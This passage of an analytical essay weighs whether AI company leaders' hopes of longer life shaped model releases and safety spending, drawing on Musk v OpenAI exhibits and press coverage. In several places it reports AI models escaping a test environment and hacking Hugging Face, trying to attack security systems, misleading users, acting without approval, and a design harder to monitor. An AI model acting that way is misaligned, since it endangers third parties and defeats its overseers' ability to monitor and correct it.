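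By September 2017 the founders had also come to fear one another. Musk wanted initial control of a new for-profit company, and Sutskever and Brockman told him in an email that this could give him absolute power over AGI, which they all feared Hassabis would gain. In the same email they told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. They had worked with Altman for nearly two years and still couldn't tell what drove him, so outsiders should be careful about claiming to know.

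The reactions to DeepMind's progress count against a strong survival motive. Someone who mainly wanted a cure for ageing could have welcomed DeepMind's lead, unless they thought its AI would be dangerous. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, because she saw very little chance of a good future otherwise. Musk didn't dispute the aim but doubted he could achieve it. Two months later she told him that OpenAI's video-game bot was improving so fast that people inside the company were apparently worried AGI would arrive sooner than they had expected. People counting on AGI to save their lives would have had some reason to welcome an earlier arrival.

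### Brockman's private notes

Brockman wrote his notes for himself, so they are the most likely place to find a motive he wouldn't share with colleagues. In them he recorded a financial motive, asking himself in 2017 what would bring him a billion dollars. When Musk's lawyer questioned him about this in May 2026, his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. He said a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) also reports from his earlier testimony that becoming a billionaire was one of his motivations.

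Brockman also wanted to escape Musk's control. TechCentral's *Greg Brockman's diary takes centre stage in Musk vs OpenAI* (2026) quotes a 2017 entry in which he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". In another entry, he considered whether to let Musk take charge or raise capital without him. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* dates that entry to August 2018, but Musk had left the board six months earlier, so August 2017 is more likely.

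Lawyers on each side interpreted these notes differently. In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that they were open to several interpretations, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026). OpenAI replied with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which printed longer passages and accused Musk of picking out misleading fragments. For example, his lawyers had quoted Brockman's conclusion that he and Sutskever truly wanted a for-profit company. In the next sentence of the notes, Brockman wrote that they also wanted to get back to work.

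In one of the longer passages, from November 2017, Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and wrote that more money wouldn't make it move faster at that point. He was worried about the billions it would need later. If he was impatient for AGI, he didn't think a lack of money was holding it back that year.

Brockman also wondered how strongly Musk believed in AGI. He wrote that Musk wasn't going to give up on Mars to pay for OpenAI, and asked why not, if Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything". The same question applies to the survival motive, because a man who expected AGI to save his life would have had good reason to pay for it before a city on Mars. Field reports that in August 2017, during the negotiations over control, Musk held back his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. He gave about $38 million altogether, far less than the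 $1 billion he had first pledged, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

In November 2018, Musk told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he no longer believed OpenAI could match Google and was trying to do it through Tesla instead. OpenAI says the talks failed because it refused to give him full control. The two accounts disagree about who was at fault, but both are about competition and control.

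### A search for ageing and death

The messages in Habryka's collection run from 2015 to 2022 and contain about 14,000 words. The words "aging", "longevity", "immortal", "lifespan" and "death" never occur in them. Field's summaries of the exhibits released up to 1 May 2026 don't mention ageing or longevity either.

A few related words do appear. "Health" is in a list of employee benefits, and "cancer" and "disease" are in a message from a New York Times employee asking for Musk's reaction to remarks by Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg had praised a system for diagnosing skin cancer with a phone and called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". Musk could easily have said that he too looked forward to medical advances, but he wrote that every powerful technology is a double-edged sword, and that people should approach AI with caution and keep it out of any one company's control.

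Brockman came closest to making a statement about survival. On 31 January 2018 he urged Musk to support more work on safety and wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war. He meant that OpenAI should be willing to lose the race if the alternative was destroying the world.

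In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team with this attitude has almost no enmity and chooses complete safety. Both someone who only wanted to stay alive and someone who cared about everybody else would agree with Brockman. In April 2018, OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and to help it instead. OpenAI gave up little by promising this while AGI seemed years away. Brockman had also described the moral high ground as OpenAI's "biggest tool", so he was thinking partly about its reputation.

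### "What happens when you die?"

The trial testimony included one exchange about a founder's own death, which Altman called "hair-raising". He testified that during the 2017 negotiations, Musk's co-founders asked him what would happen to his control of the company when he died. According to Altman, Musk answered that he hadn't thought about it much, but that perhaps he should pass it to his children.

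Musk was asked who would inherit control of AGI, and his reported answer would have left it to his family. This is weak evidence against a survival motive, because a man who expected AGI to keep him alive might have said so, or at least thought the question premature. His answer is closer to a legacy motive, but he had been asked directly about succession, and leaving property to one's children is an ordinary answer.

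The story comes from Musk's opponents. OpenAI told it in its January 2026 post, and Altman repeated it in court four months later, about nine years after the conversation. Accounts of his testimony differ slightly. In The Verge's *A particularly "hair-raising moment" for Altman was a succession plan from Musk* (2026), Altman asks the question himself, but Bloomberg quotes him attributing it to his co-founders. Zilis's notes from August 2017 confirm that Brockman and Sutskever were worried about control at the time. They insisted that control of the company be spread among more people after two or three years, whatever happened to them.

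The founders were all too young for death to be a strong reason to hurry. In July 2017, when Musk was 46 and Altman 32, Sutskever thought AGI might be possible within six to eight years. At the illustrative death rates used earlier, Musk had about a 96% chance of living eight more years, and Altman about 99%. Getting AGI a year sooner would have raised Musk's chance of living to see it by less than one percentage point. If either man believed AI might kill everyone, as Musk's emails suggest he did, wanting to survive was a reason to spend longer on safety.

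### Documents from other companies

The case also made public documents from OpenAI's partners and rivals. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, and in return wanted OpenAI to try its software and promote it to other developers. The draft terms list Microsoft's goals as publicity and a new audience of programmers. Musk wrote that the offer made him nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the requirement to promote its products.

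Field's later list includes texts between Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies compete with OpenAI and with each other. In December 2024, Zuckerberg told Musk that Meta had written to California's attorney general in support of Musk's lawsuit. Two months later, Musk asked whether Zuckerberg would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. Zuckerberg asked to discuss it live, so the texts don't show what he thought. The messages are evidence of rivalry among the leaders of three frontier developers, but neither man explains in them how fast any of the three wanted to build AGI.

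Sergey Brin's 2025 memo about the final race to AGI gives a reason for speed but doesn't mention living longer. He was trying to motivate Google's staff, though, and a wish to live longer would have been out of place in a memo about working hours even if he had one.

### How much the silence counts

The absence of a motive from these documents is strong evidence against it only if someone who had the motive would probably have mentioned it. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that a founder's hope of living longer affected his decisions. If a founder with that motive had a 10% chance of mentioning it in the released documents, finding no mention lowers the reader's estimate to 47%. If the chance of a mention was 50%, the estimate falls to 33%, and if it was 90%, the estimate falls to 9%.

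Even a founder who hoped to live longer would probably not have mentioned it in these emails. Altman made his remark about uploading his brain in March 2018. Habryka's collection for that month includes an update from Zilis about Altman's plan to cap investors' returns at 50 times their money, but nothing about living longer. So at least one founder had such a hope without it appearing in these emails. The emails are still evidence that he didn't use it to persuade his colleagues.

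People also keep sensitive matters out of email. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he preferred not to put his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in writing, and suggested talking in person. One reader of Habryka's collection argued that powerful people generally discuss power by phone to avoid leaving a record. Another thought this was overstated because Musk and Altman had clearly thought about AI outside these emails, having both read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and each met him in 2015. Either way, the founders had many conversations that outsiders have no record of.

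The absence of any mention of living longer means more in the email that Sutskever and Brockman sent in September 2017 under the subject "Honest Thoughts", because they were trying to confess whatever had distorted their judgement. They admitted that the prospect of financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from objecting to Musk's demand for control. If a hope of living longer had also affected their view of who should control AGI, this email was a natural place to say so. But they may have left it out because it seemed irrelevant to a dispute about shares and board seats.

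Brockman's notes are harder to judge because only excerpts are public. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Brockman had put his own interests before the charity's, so they would probably have quoted any line they found about wanting AGI in time to save his own life. But they may not have had all his notes, and they would have had no reason to quote one about wanting to cure his wife's illness, because it would have won him sympathy.

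A more serious limitation is that Habryka's collection has nothing between March 2019 and October 2022, and ends a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is good evidence about why the founders wanted an alternative to Google and why they needed so much money, but contains almost nothing about why OpenAI released any particular model when it did. More of Brockman's notes may come out. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times, Authors Seek OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in January 2026, newspapers and authors suing OpenAI over copyright asked a court to make it hand over parts of his notebook. The plaintiffs want to know how OpenAI trained its models on their work, so the pages they requested may have nothing to do with his reasons for wanting AGI.

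## Decisions on when to release models

The released emails end a month before ChatGPT came out, so evidence about the reasons for that launch and later ones has to come from other sources. Journalists have interviewed staff who took part, and by 2026 OpenAI was publishing its own explanations when it delayed a model. These sources are less private than a diary, but they concern actual launch dates, and some of the people interviewed had objected to those dates.

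### ChatGPT, November 2022

In autumn 2022 OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-4 and planned to release it early the next year, along with a few chatbots. Instead it launched ChatGPT on 30 November, using an older model. In a June 2026 report carried by Inside Retail, Reuters traced the change to a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman heard it in mid-November and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one person recalled. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, an article reprinted by Khaleej Times, gives the same worry about rivals as a reason, along with executives' belief that feedback on an old model would help them improve the new one.

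People who spoke under their own names gave other reasons. According to Techyes (2024), two members of the team, Kim and Fedus, said that the co-founder John Schulman cast the deciding vote. He and Altman thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that executives spent a whole meeting on whether to release ChatGPT. In the excerpt that OODA Loop reproduces, he recalls that Altman favoured "just trying it". Brockman told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI was very impressed by the chatbot. Willison (2025) recounts that the company had shelved it that autumn and revived it in November, after its more specialised alternatives failed to catch on with staff.

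These accounts could all be true, since Altman could have ordered a quick launch because of Anthropic while Schulman settled the argument about whether to go ahead. But a wish to share AI with the public is easier to admit to than fear of a rival, and Reuters' sources for the rumour were anonymous. Altman may also have acted partly from habit. He used to run Y Combinator, which, according to Analytics India Magazine's *The YC Midas Touch that Turned OpenAI into Gold*, teaches startups to fail fast and adapt faster.

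Kim and Fedus recall that the staff who wanted to wait hoped for a more polished product or a better model. Reuters does not identify any safety test that OpenAI dropped to meet the two-week deadline. The launch affected risk mainly by making other companies hurry.

Of the people involved, only Altman has a documented hope of living longer. He had put $180 million into Retro the year before. But the early launch could have done very little for his own survival. It came about three and a half months before GPT-4. If it also brought AGI forward by that much, to 2030, when Altman will be 45, his chance of living to see AGI would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point on the death rates used earlier. An equal increase in the chance of a catastrophe from launching early would cancel that gain.

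The calculation doesn't rule out the motive, because someone who saw no danger in a chatbot might launch early for even a tiny gain. The commercial gain from launching early was much larger. Anthropic released its own chatbot a few months later and, according to Reuters, spent about three years catching up.

### Google and Bard

ChatGPT's success led Google's management to declare a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bard's promotional material included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Analytics India Magazine reports that ChatGPT also led Baidu, the Chinese search company, to speed up work on its chatbot.

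Pichai ran Google, but The New York Times reported in January 2023 that he had brought Page and Brin back to review its AI plans. It also reported that Google had set up a faster internal review for approving AI products. In April, Bloomberg reported that some employees who tested Bard before its launch had asked Google not to release it.

Google had been experimenting with chatbots without rushing to release them before a rival's chatbot became a hit in late 2022. The rival's success explains the timing of Google's change better than Page and Brin's interest in health research does. Page had founded Calico and Brin had given heavily to research on Parkinson's disease, but both had been interested in health research for about ten years by then, and they had controlled Alphabet's votes throughout.

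The best reply is that a hope can have little effect on decisions until it seems achievable. ChatGPT may have strengthened Page's or Brin's existing hope of living longer by persuading him that AGI would come in his lifetime. A critic would need a remark by either man linking Bard to his own health or lifespan to support this, but searches of accounts of the launch found none. Competition explains the timing of the launch without any such hope.

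### GPT-4o, May 2024

By 2024 OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as helping people make bioweapons. It had also written a Preparedness Framework, its rules for which dangers to test for and which safeguards to require. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply those rules. The Washington Post described what happened in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted.

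OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May, and the company invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to finish in time, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but he too called the timing "squeezed". OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leadership, that the group would have little time for this work. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. Even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass the tests.

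The preparedness team had also agreed on a fallback plan in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would keep the launch date but release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked.

That is an odd priority for someone impatient for a cure, since releasing an older model on schedule doesn't bring AGI closer. It makes more sense for a company planning an announcement. The Post doesn't explain why the leaders chose that date, but OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference began.

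Two former employees publicly criticised OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, said he had seen safety work rushed to meet a shipping date. Both men had reason to think badly of OpenAI's leaders, and they blamed products and deadlines. Their accounts do not support the critics' view, though they may not have known what those leaders privately hoped for.

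### From months to days, April 2025

A year later the Financial Times reported that short testing periods had become normal at OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that evaluators had six months with GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week. One tester called the new practice reckless and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

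Windows Central quotes the tester's reason: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework.

The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair. GPT-4 was a large step beyond anything OpenAI had released, and smaller steps may need less testing. A company that releases a new model every few months also can't test each one separately for half a year. But as the tester pointed out, the models were becoming more capable of causing harm.

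The coverage describes a general practice, so it names no single decision or person behind it. It does allow a rough check on age, which should matter if leaders hurry to save their own lives. Between GPT-4's release and April 2025, Altman's yearly chance of dying rose by about a fifth on the illustrative rates, from a very low level, while the shortest testing windows fell by more than 95%. Being two years older can't explain a cut that large. He might have become much more confident that AI would lengthen his life, but the tester attributed the cut to demand.

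### Astra, 2026

In 2026 OpenAI began to announce delays. On 7 August it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which said that its next model, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Other OpenAI models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

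The delay was short. On 1 September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards were good enough. Astra had refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI released the model to a limited group as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

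Even a leader who badly wanted to live longer would have had little reason to resist the delay, because a healthy 41-year-old, Altman's age at the time, has about a 0.02% chance of dying in four weeks. The delay is therefore weak evidence against a survival motive, but it shows that OpenAI could put off a release when its own rules called for it.

The dispute just before the release was mainly about the model's design. An ordinary reasoning model writes out its steps as text, which people or other software can check for signs of trouble. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that part of Astra instead passes its calculations through the same block of the network several times without producing text. Studies have found that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote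 that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the method so that people could still read the model's reasoning. Several critics were less worried about Astra itself than about rivals copying the design and taking it further. OpenAI released Astra even though it acknowledged the same day that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

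Kahn connects the design to cost, because business customers were complaining about their AI bills. Hiding some of the reasoning has another commercial advantage, which is that competitors find it harder to copy a model by training on its output. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week.

Altman defended a wide release on other grounds. In an August post quoted in Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be ‘Generally Available’* (2026), he argued against reserving powerful models for "a chosen few". Brockman told reporters at the launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He doesn't mention disease or ageing in Axios' report of the briefing, though two months later he would speak of death becoming a choice. The briefing would have been a natural place to bring up a leader's hope of longer life if that had been part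 of the case for releasing Astra.

### Models that companies held back

OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September the company announced that it would not go ahead with the launch. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports. She told the BBC that the model sometimes misled users about what it was doing or acted without approval, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*.

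NPR attributes the decision to hold the model back to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. It doesn't mention the board's safety committee, which has the power to halt a release. OpenAI also had other reasons to look careful that week. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Altman had recently joined other leaders in calling for a slowdown. OpenAI also had less to lose by holding the model back than it would have had a year earlier, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that month, according to Gangwar.

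Still, a leader in a hurry for medical progress should have wanted this model more than most others, because an AI that works for longer without help can do more research. But it is hard to infer motives from a release decision, because a company can withhold a model from the public and keep using it for its own research. A pause in training would set back an impatient leader more than a postponed launch would.

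Anthropic provides two more examples. It trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but did not release it to the public, later explaining that it wanted to do safety research first. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos only to a small group of partners so that the software industry could prepare for a system that had already found thousands of serious security flaws. Willison (2026) supported this decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic released a safer version in June, and one of its product heads told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative".

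His father's death gives Amodei a reason to want faster cures, yet his company, Anthropic, has twice held back its strongest model. In 2022, it had a chatbot ready before OpenAI launched ChatGPT but did not release it first. These decisions don't prove that the death has no effect on him, but they are evidence against the idea that a personal stake in faster cures reliably makes leaders release early.

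Commercial pressure doesn't always favour speed, because investors can ask for caution too. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved plans for an erotic chatbot after employees and investors raised concerns about emotional dependence and access by minors, according to Business Today (2026). This was a much smaller decision than releasing a frontier model.

### What Hassabis would have done

Hassabis is one of the few AI leaders who have described how quickly they would have released AI if they had no rivals. In 2025 he told the Guardian that he would have left it in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". Cleo Abram asked him about this remark in a 2026 interview.

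He told her that in his ideal world the best scientists would work together on the last stages of AGI, as physicists do at CERN, and make sure they understood each step. That might take one or two decades longer, but in the meantime specialised systems like AlphaFold could produce cures and new materials. He said it hadn't happened that way partly because technology is unpredictable, and language had turned out to be much easier for AI than he and others expected. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT. He blamed the hurry since then on a "ferocious commercial pressure race that everyone's locked into", along with rivalry between the United States and China.

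Few leaders have stronger medical hopes for AI than Hassabis. He told Abram that improving human health was the best use of AI, and he looked forward to cures that would let people live "longer, healthier lives". Yet he says he would have preferred to wait. If AGI is five years away at the present pace, then at 49 he had about a 97% chance of living to see it, based on the illustrative death rates. A ten-year delay would reduce that to about 87%, and a twenty-year delay to about 68%. If he were counting on AGI to save his life, he would be unlikely to call such a delay ideal.

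He might not need AGI for that, though, because his plan keeps medical AI running throughout. If he expects medical AI to cure most diseases, he would lose much less from a slower route to AGI. So the remark doesn't prove that he has no wish to live longer, but it does show that someone can have strong hopes for medical progress and still prefer to develop AGI slowly.

Hassabis had said something similar before the race began, which suggests the statement wasn't just hindsight. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, he told Time, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He complained that some people in the field didn't realise they were handling dangerous material, as Perrigo recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025). By then he had also acted on the medical half of his preference. DeepMind had given scientists free access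 to AlphaFold's predicted protein structures, and Isomorphic Labs already existed.

The story does flatter him. It portrays him as a careful scientist who hurried because less careful competitors forced him to, and nobody can test what he would have done without them. It also excuses releases he has since overseen at Google. Google may also have had reasons other than caution for not launching a chatbot before 2022, since one could have damaged its reputation and search business.

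Hassabis also conceded to Abram that the fast route has sped up progress, given the public time to get used to AI, and let millions of users find faults that a company's own testers miss. These advantages undercut the idea that he has been pushed along entirely against his will. They also give him a reason to keep releasing models that has nothing to do with his own lifespan.

When Abram asked at the end of the interview what he hoped people would say at his funeral, he answered that his life had been of benefit and service to humanity. This is a mild form of the legacy motive, expressed in response to a direct question. He could earn such a reputation by being careful as well as by being first.

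### The four conditions

The table below compares each release with the four conditions for a hope of living longer to explain a risk decision. The first two conditions share a column.

| Decision | Hope, and belief that AI will fulfil it in time | Weight in the decision | Different from a leader without the hope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Altman hoped to live longer; how far he was counting on AI is unclear | None recorded; staff cite a rival, feedback and public access | No sign of it; fear of a rival is enough |
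| Bard, 2023 | Page and Brin funded health research; nothing comparable found for Pichai | None recorded | Unlikely; Google hurried only after ChatGPT |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | As for ChatGPT | None recorded; former staff cite products and deadlines | Unlikely; the fallback plan protected the date |
| Shorter tests, 2025 | No individual decision-maker named | None recorded; a tester cites demand | Can't be judged without knowing who decided |
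| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Altman as before; Brockman thinks AI could make death a choice but gives no date | None recorded; OpenAI cites security for the delay | No sign of it; rivals launched in the same week |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | As for GPT-6 Astra | None recorded; OpenAI cites the model's conduct | No; OpenAI held the model back |
| Claude, 2022, and Mythos, 2026 | Amodei has a bereavement motive and expects rapid medical progress | None recorded; Anthropic cites safety | No; Anthropic held both models back |

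No source shows that a hope of living longer influenced any of these decisions. That absence means more for ChatGPT and GPT-4o than it would if the only sources were company announcements, in which no company would admit to such a motive. Journalists spoke to people who knew about those two decisions, and some of them were angry and had no obvious reason to protect their leaders by leaving out the motive, if they knew of it.

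The accounts contain little about legacy either. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each wanted to go public before the other, partly to establish its chief executive as the leading voice in AI. That motive concerns current status rather than legacy, and the decision was about a stock-market listing rather than a model release.

### Entering the race and setting its pace

Critics can reasonably reply that a hope of living longer might explain why these leaders went into AI without affecting how they compete. Someone could found an AI company because he wants to live for centuries, then choose every launch date by watching his competitors, as anybody in his position would. Staff would remember launch discussions about rivals and deadlines, because the hope had influenced only the decision to found the company, years earlier.

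A motive of that kind could still make AI more dangerous. In the race model described earlier, adding a team often leads every team to take less care. For example, Reuters reported that Altman hurried ChatGPT's launch because of a rumour about Anthropic, which Amodei and his colleagues had founded. The death of Amodei's father had helped draw him into AI, so it may have contributed to a rival's rushed launch, even though Amodei was holding back his own chatbot at the time.

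But that chain involves bereavement and, when Amodei left OpenAI, a promise to put safety first, rather than a wish to save his own life. Hassabis told Abram that he went into AI because of the big questions about reality and consciousness, and to advance science and medicine. OpenAI's founders wrote to one another about Google. The evidence that personal hopes drew people into the field is fairly good, but most of it concerns motives other than survival.

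It is also hard to know how much any one founder's entry mattered. With trillions of dollars at stake, investors who couldn't back Altman or Amodei might have backed someone else. A founder's hope of living longer would then have affected who runs the company but had little effect on the speed of the race. This is less likely for the earliest entrants, such as DeepMind in 2010, because few investors took AGI seriously then and a founder's conviction mattered more.

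Leaders also continue to choose whether to stay in the race. A chief executive can resign, as Leike and other senior staff did, although Hassabis describes everyone as locked in. Those who stay may hope to live longer, but they could equally be staying for money or because they believe a replacement would be less careful. To separate these motives, investigators would have to compare people who accepted a chance to join or remain with people who turned down the same chance, and ask whether those who declined cared less about living longer.

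The reply that hope only drew leaders into AI, while competition sets the pace of releases, also contradicts part of the original claim, which was that hope makes leaders release models sooner than they otherwise would. If the reply is right, a leader who lost all interest in living longer would keep the same release schedule, and one who kept that interest would slow down once his competitors did, provided he was young enough to wait.

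## Decisions on safety spending and on slowing down

A company can also take risks without launching anything, by giving its safety researchers too little computing power or by withdrawing a promise to stop development. Here a survival motive ought to make leaders more careful, since by Jones's calculation anyone who hopes for a very long life has a selfish reason to pay for safety. A leader who expects AI to save his life and still neglects safety research must think the danger is small or the research is useless, or care more about something else.

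### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team led by Sutskever and Leike. The team was to spend four years working out how to control AI far more capable than people. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to that share. It had to rely on OpenAI's regular computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

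The promise was generous but vague. One of Fortune's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI was keeping to the schedule, but it dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned and before the fourth year began. The promise was also based on OpenAI's computing power in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. If the total had doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would have been about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year.

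A leader counting on superintelligence to keep him alive would have wanted this research more than almost any other, because it concerned whether people could control such a system. The shortfall is therefore some evidence against a strong survival motive at the top of OpenAI. Competition explains the shortfall more easily, since using chips to serve customers or train the next product brings in money. Leike complained when he left that products had come first.

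Another possibility is that Altman doubted the research. Tech Brew quotes him as saying that his "vibes" were a poor match for much traditional safety work, and that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Someone who hopes for a very long life can still decline to fund research they think won't work.

### Staff, budgets and what they count

Figures on staffing are scarcer. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) listed further departures from OpenAI's safety staff, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told the magazine that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. His estimate excludes other safety staff, such as those who try to stop ChatGPT from giving harmful answers.

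These numbers are more than two years old, and the 1–2% describes a team that no longer exists, so neither is a guide to what OpenAI spends now. Anthropic's chief executive gives no figure in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. He counts informing the public and arguing for regulation among those efforts, as well as technical research.

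One figure is based on chips, another on people and the third on "efforts". A fair comparison would need the same unit and the same list of activities for each company. Without one, nobody can say whether leaders who hope to live longer spend a smaller share on safety.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Written promises are easier to compare because the companies publish the text and usually explain the changes. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, around the time of the reports about shortened testing. When announcing it, OpenAI said "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

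OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism anyway.

Someone who only wanted to stay alive could accept this reasoning, because strict safeguards at OpenAI protect everyone less if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model. But the rules allow OpenAI to relax them in response to a rival's behaviour, and a leader in a hurry for cures would have had more use for an exception covering models of great medical value.

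Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that promise in the third version of the policy, announced on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. It therefore turned some of its own obligations, including a demanding standard of security against sophisticated hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any protection it already had.

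Anthropic reasoned in a blog post that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that in a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

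Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", as does *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

Amodei links his father's death to the need for speed, but that motive doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic, the company he runs, dropped its promise to pause. His father died in 2006, so Amodei had the same motive when Anthropic made the promise in 2023 as when it withdrew it, whereas the competition had changed. He may also have come to believe that cures were much closer, which would make a pause seem more harmful, but Anthropic doesn't mention this in any of the explanations quoted here.

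Blaming rivals can be a convenient excuse, but it was an unflattering one for Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer give any weight to such promises from AI companies.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

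A slowdown that binds everyone should appeal to leaders who feel unable to slow down because of competition, and annoy those who are impatient for a cure. In 2026 several leaders had a chance to say whether they wanted such a slowdown.

Employees spoke first, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which was published in July with 1,171 signatures. It warns that AI companies could be close to automating their own research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace.

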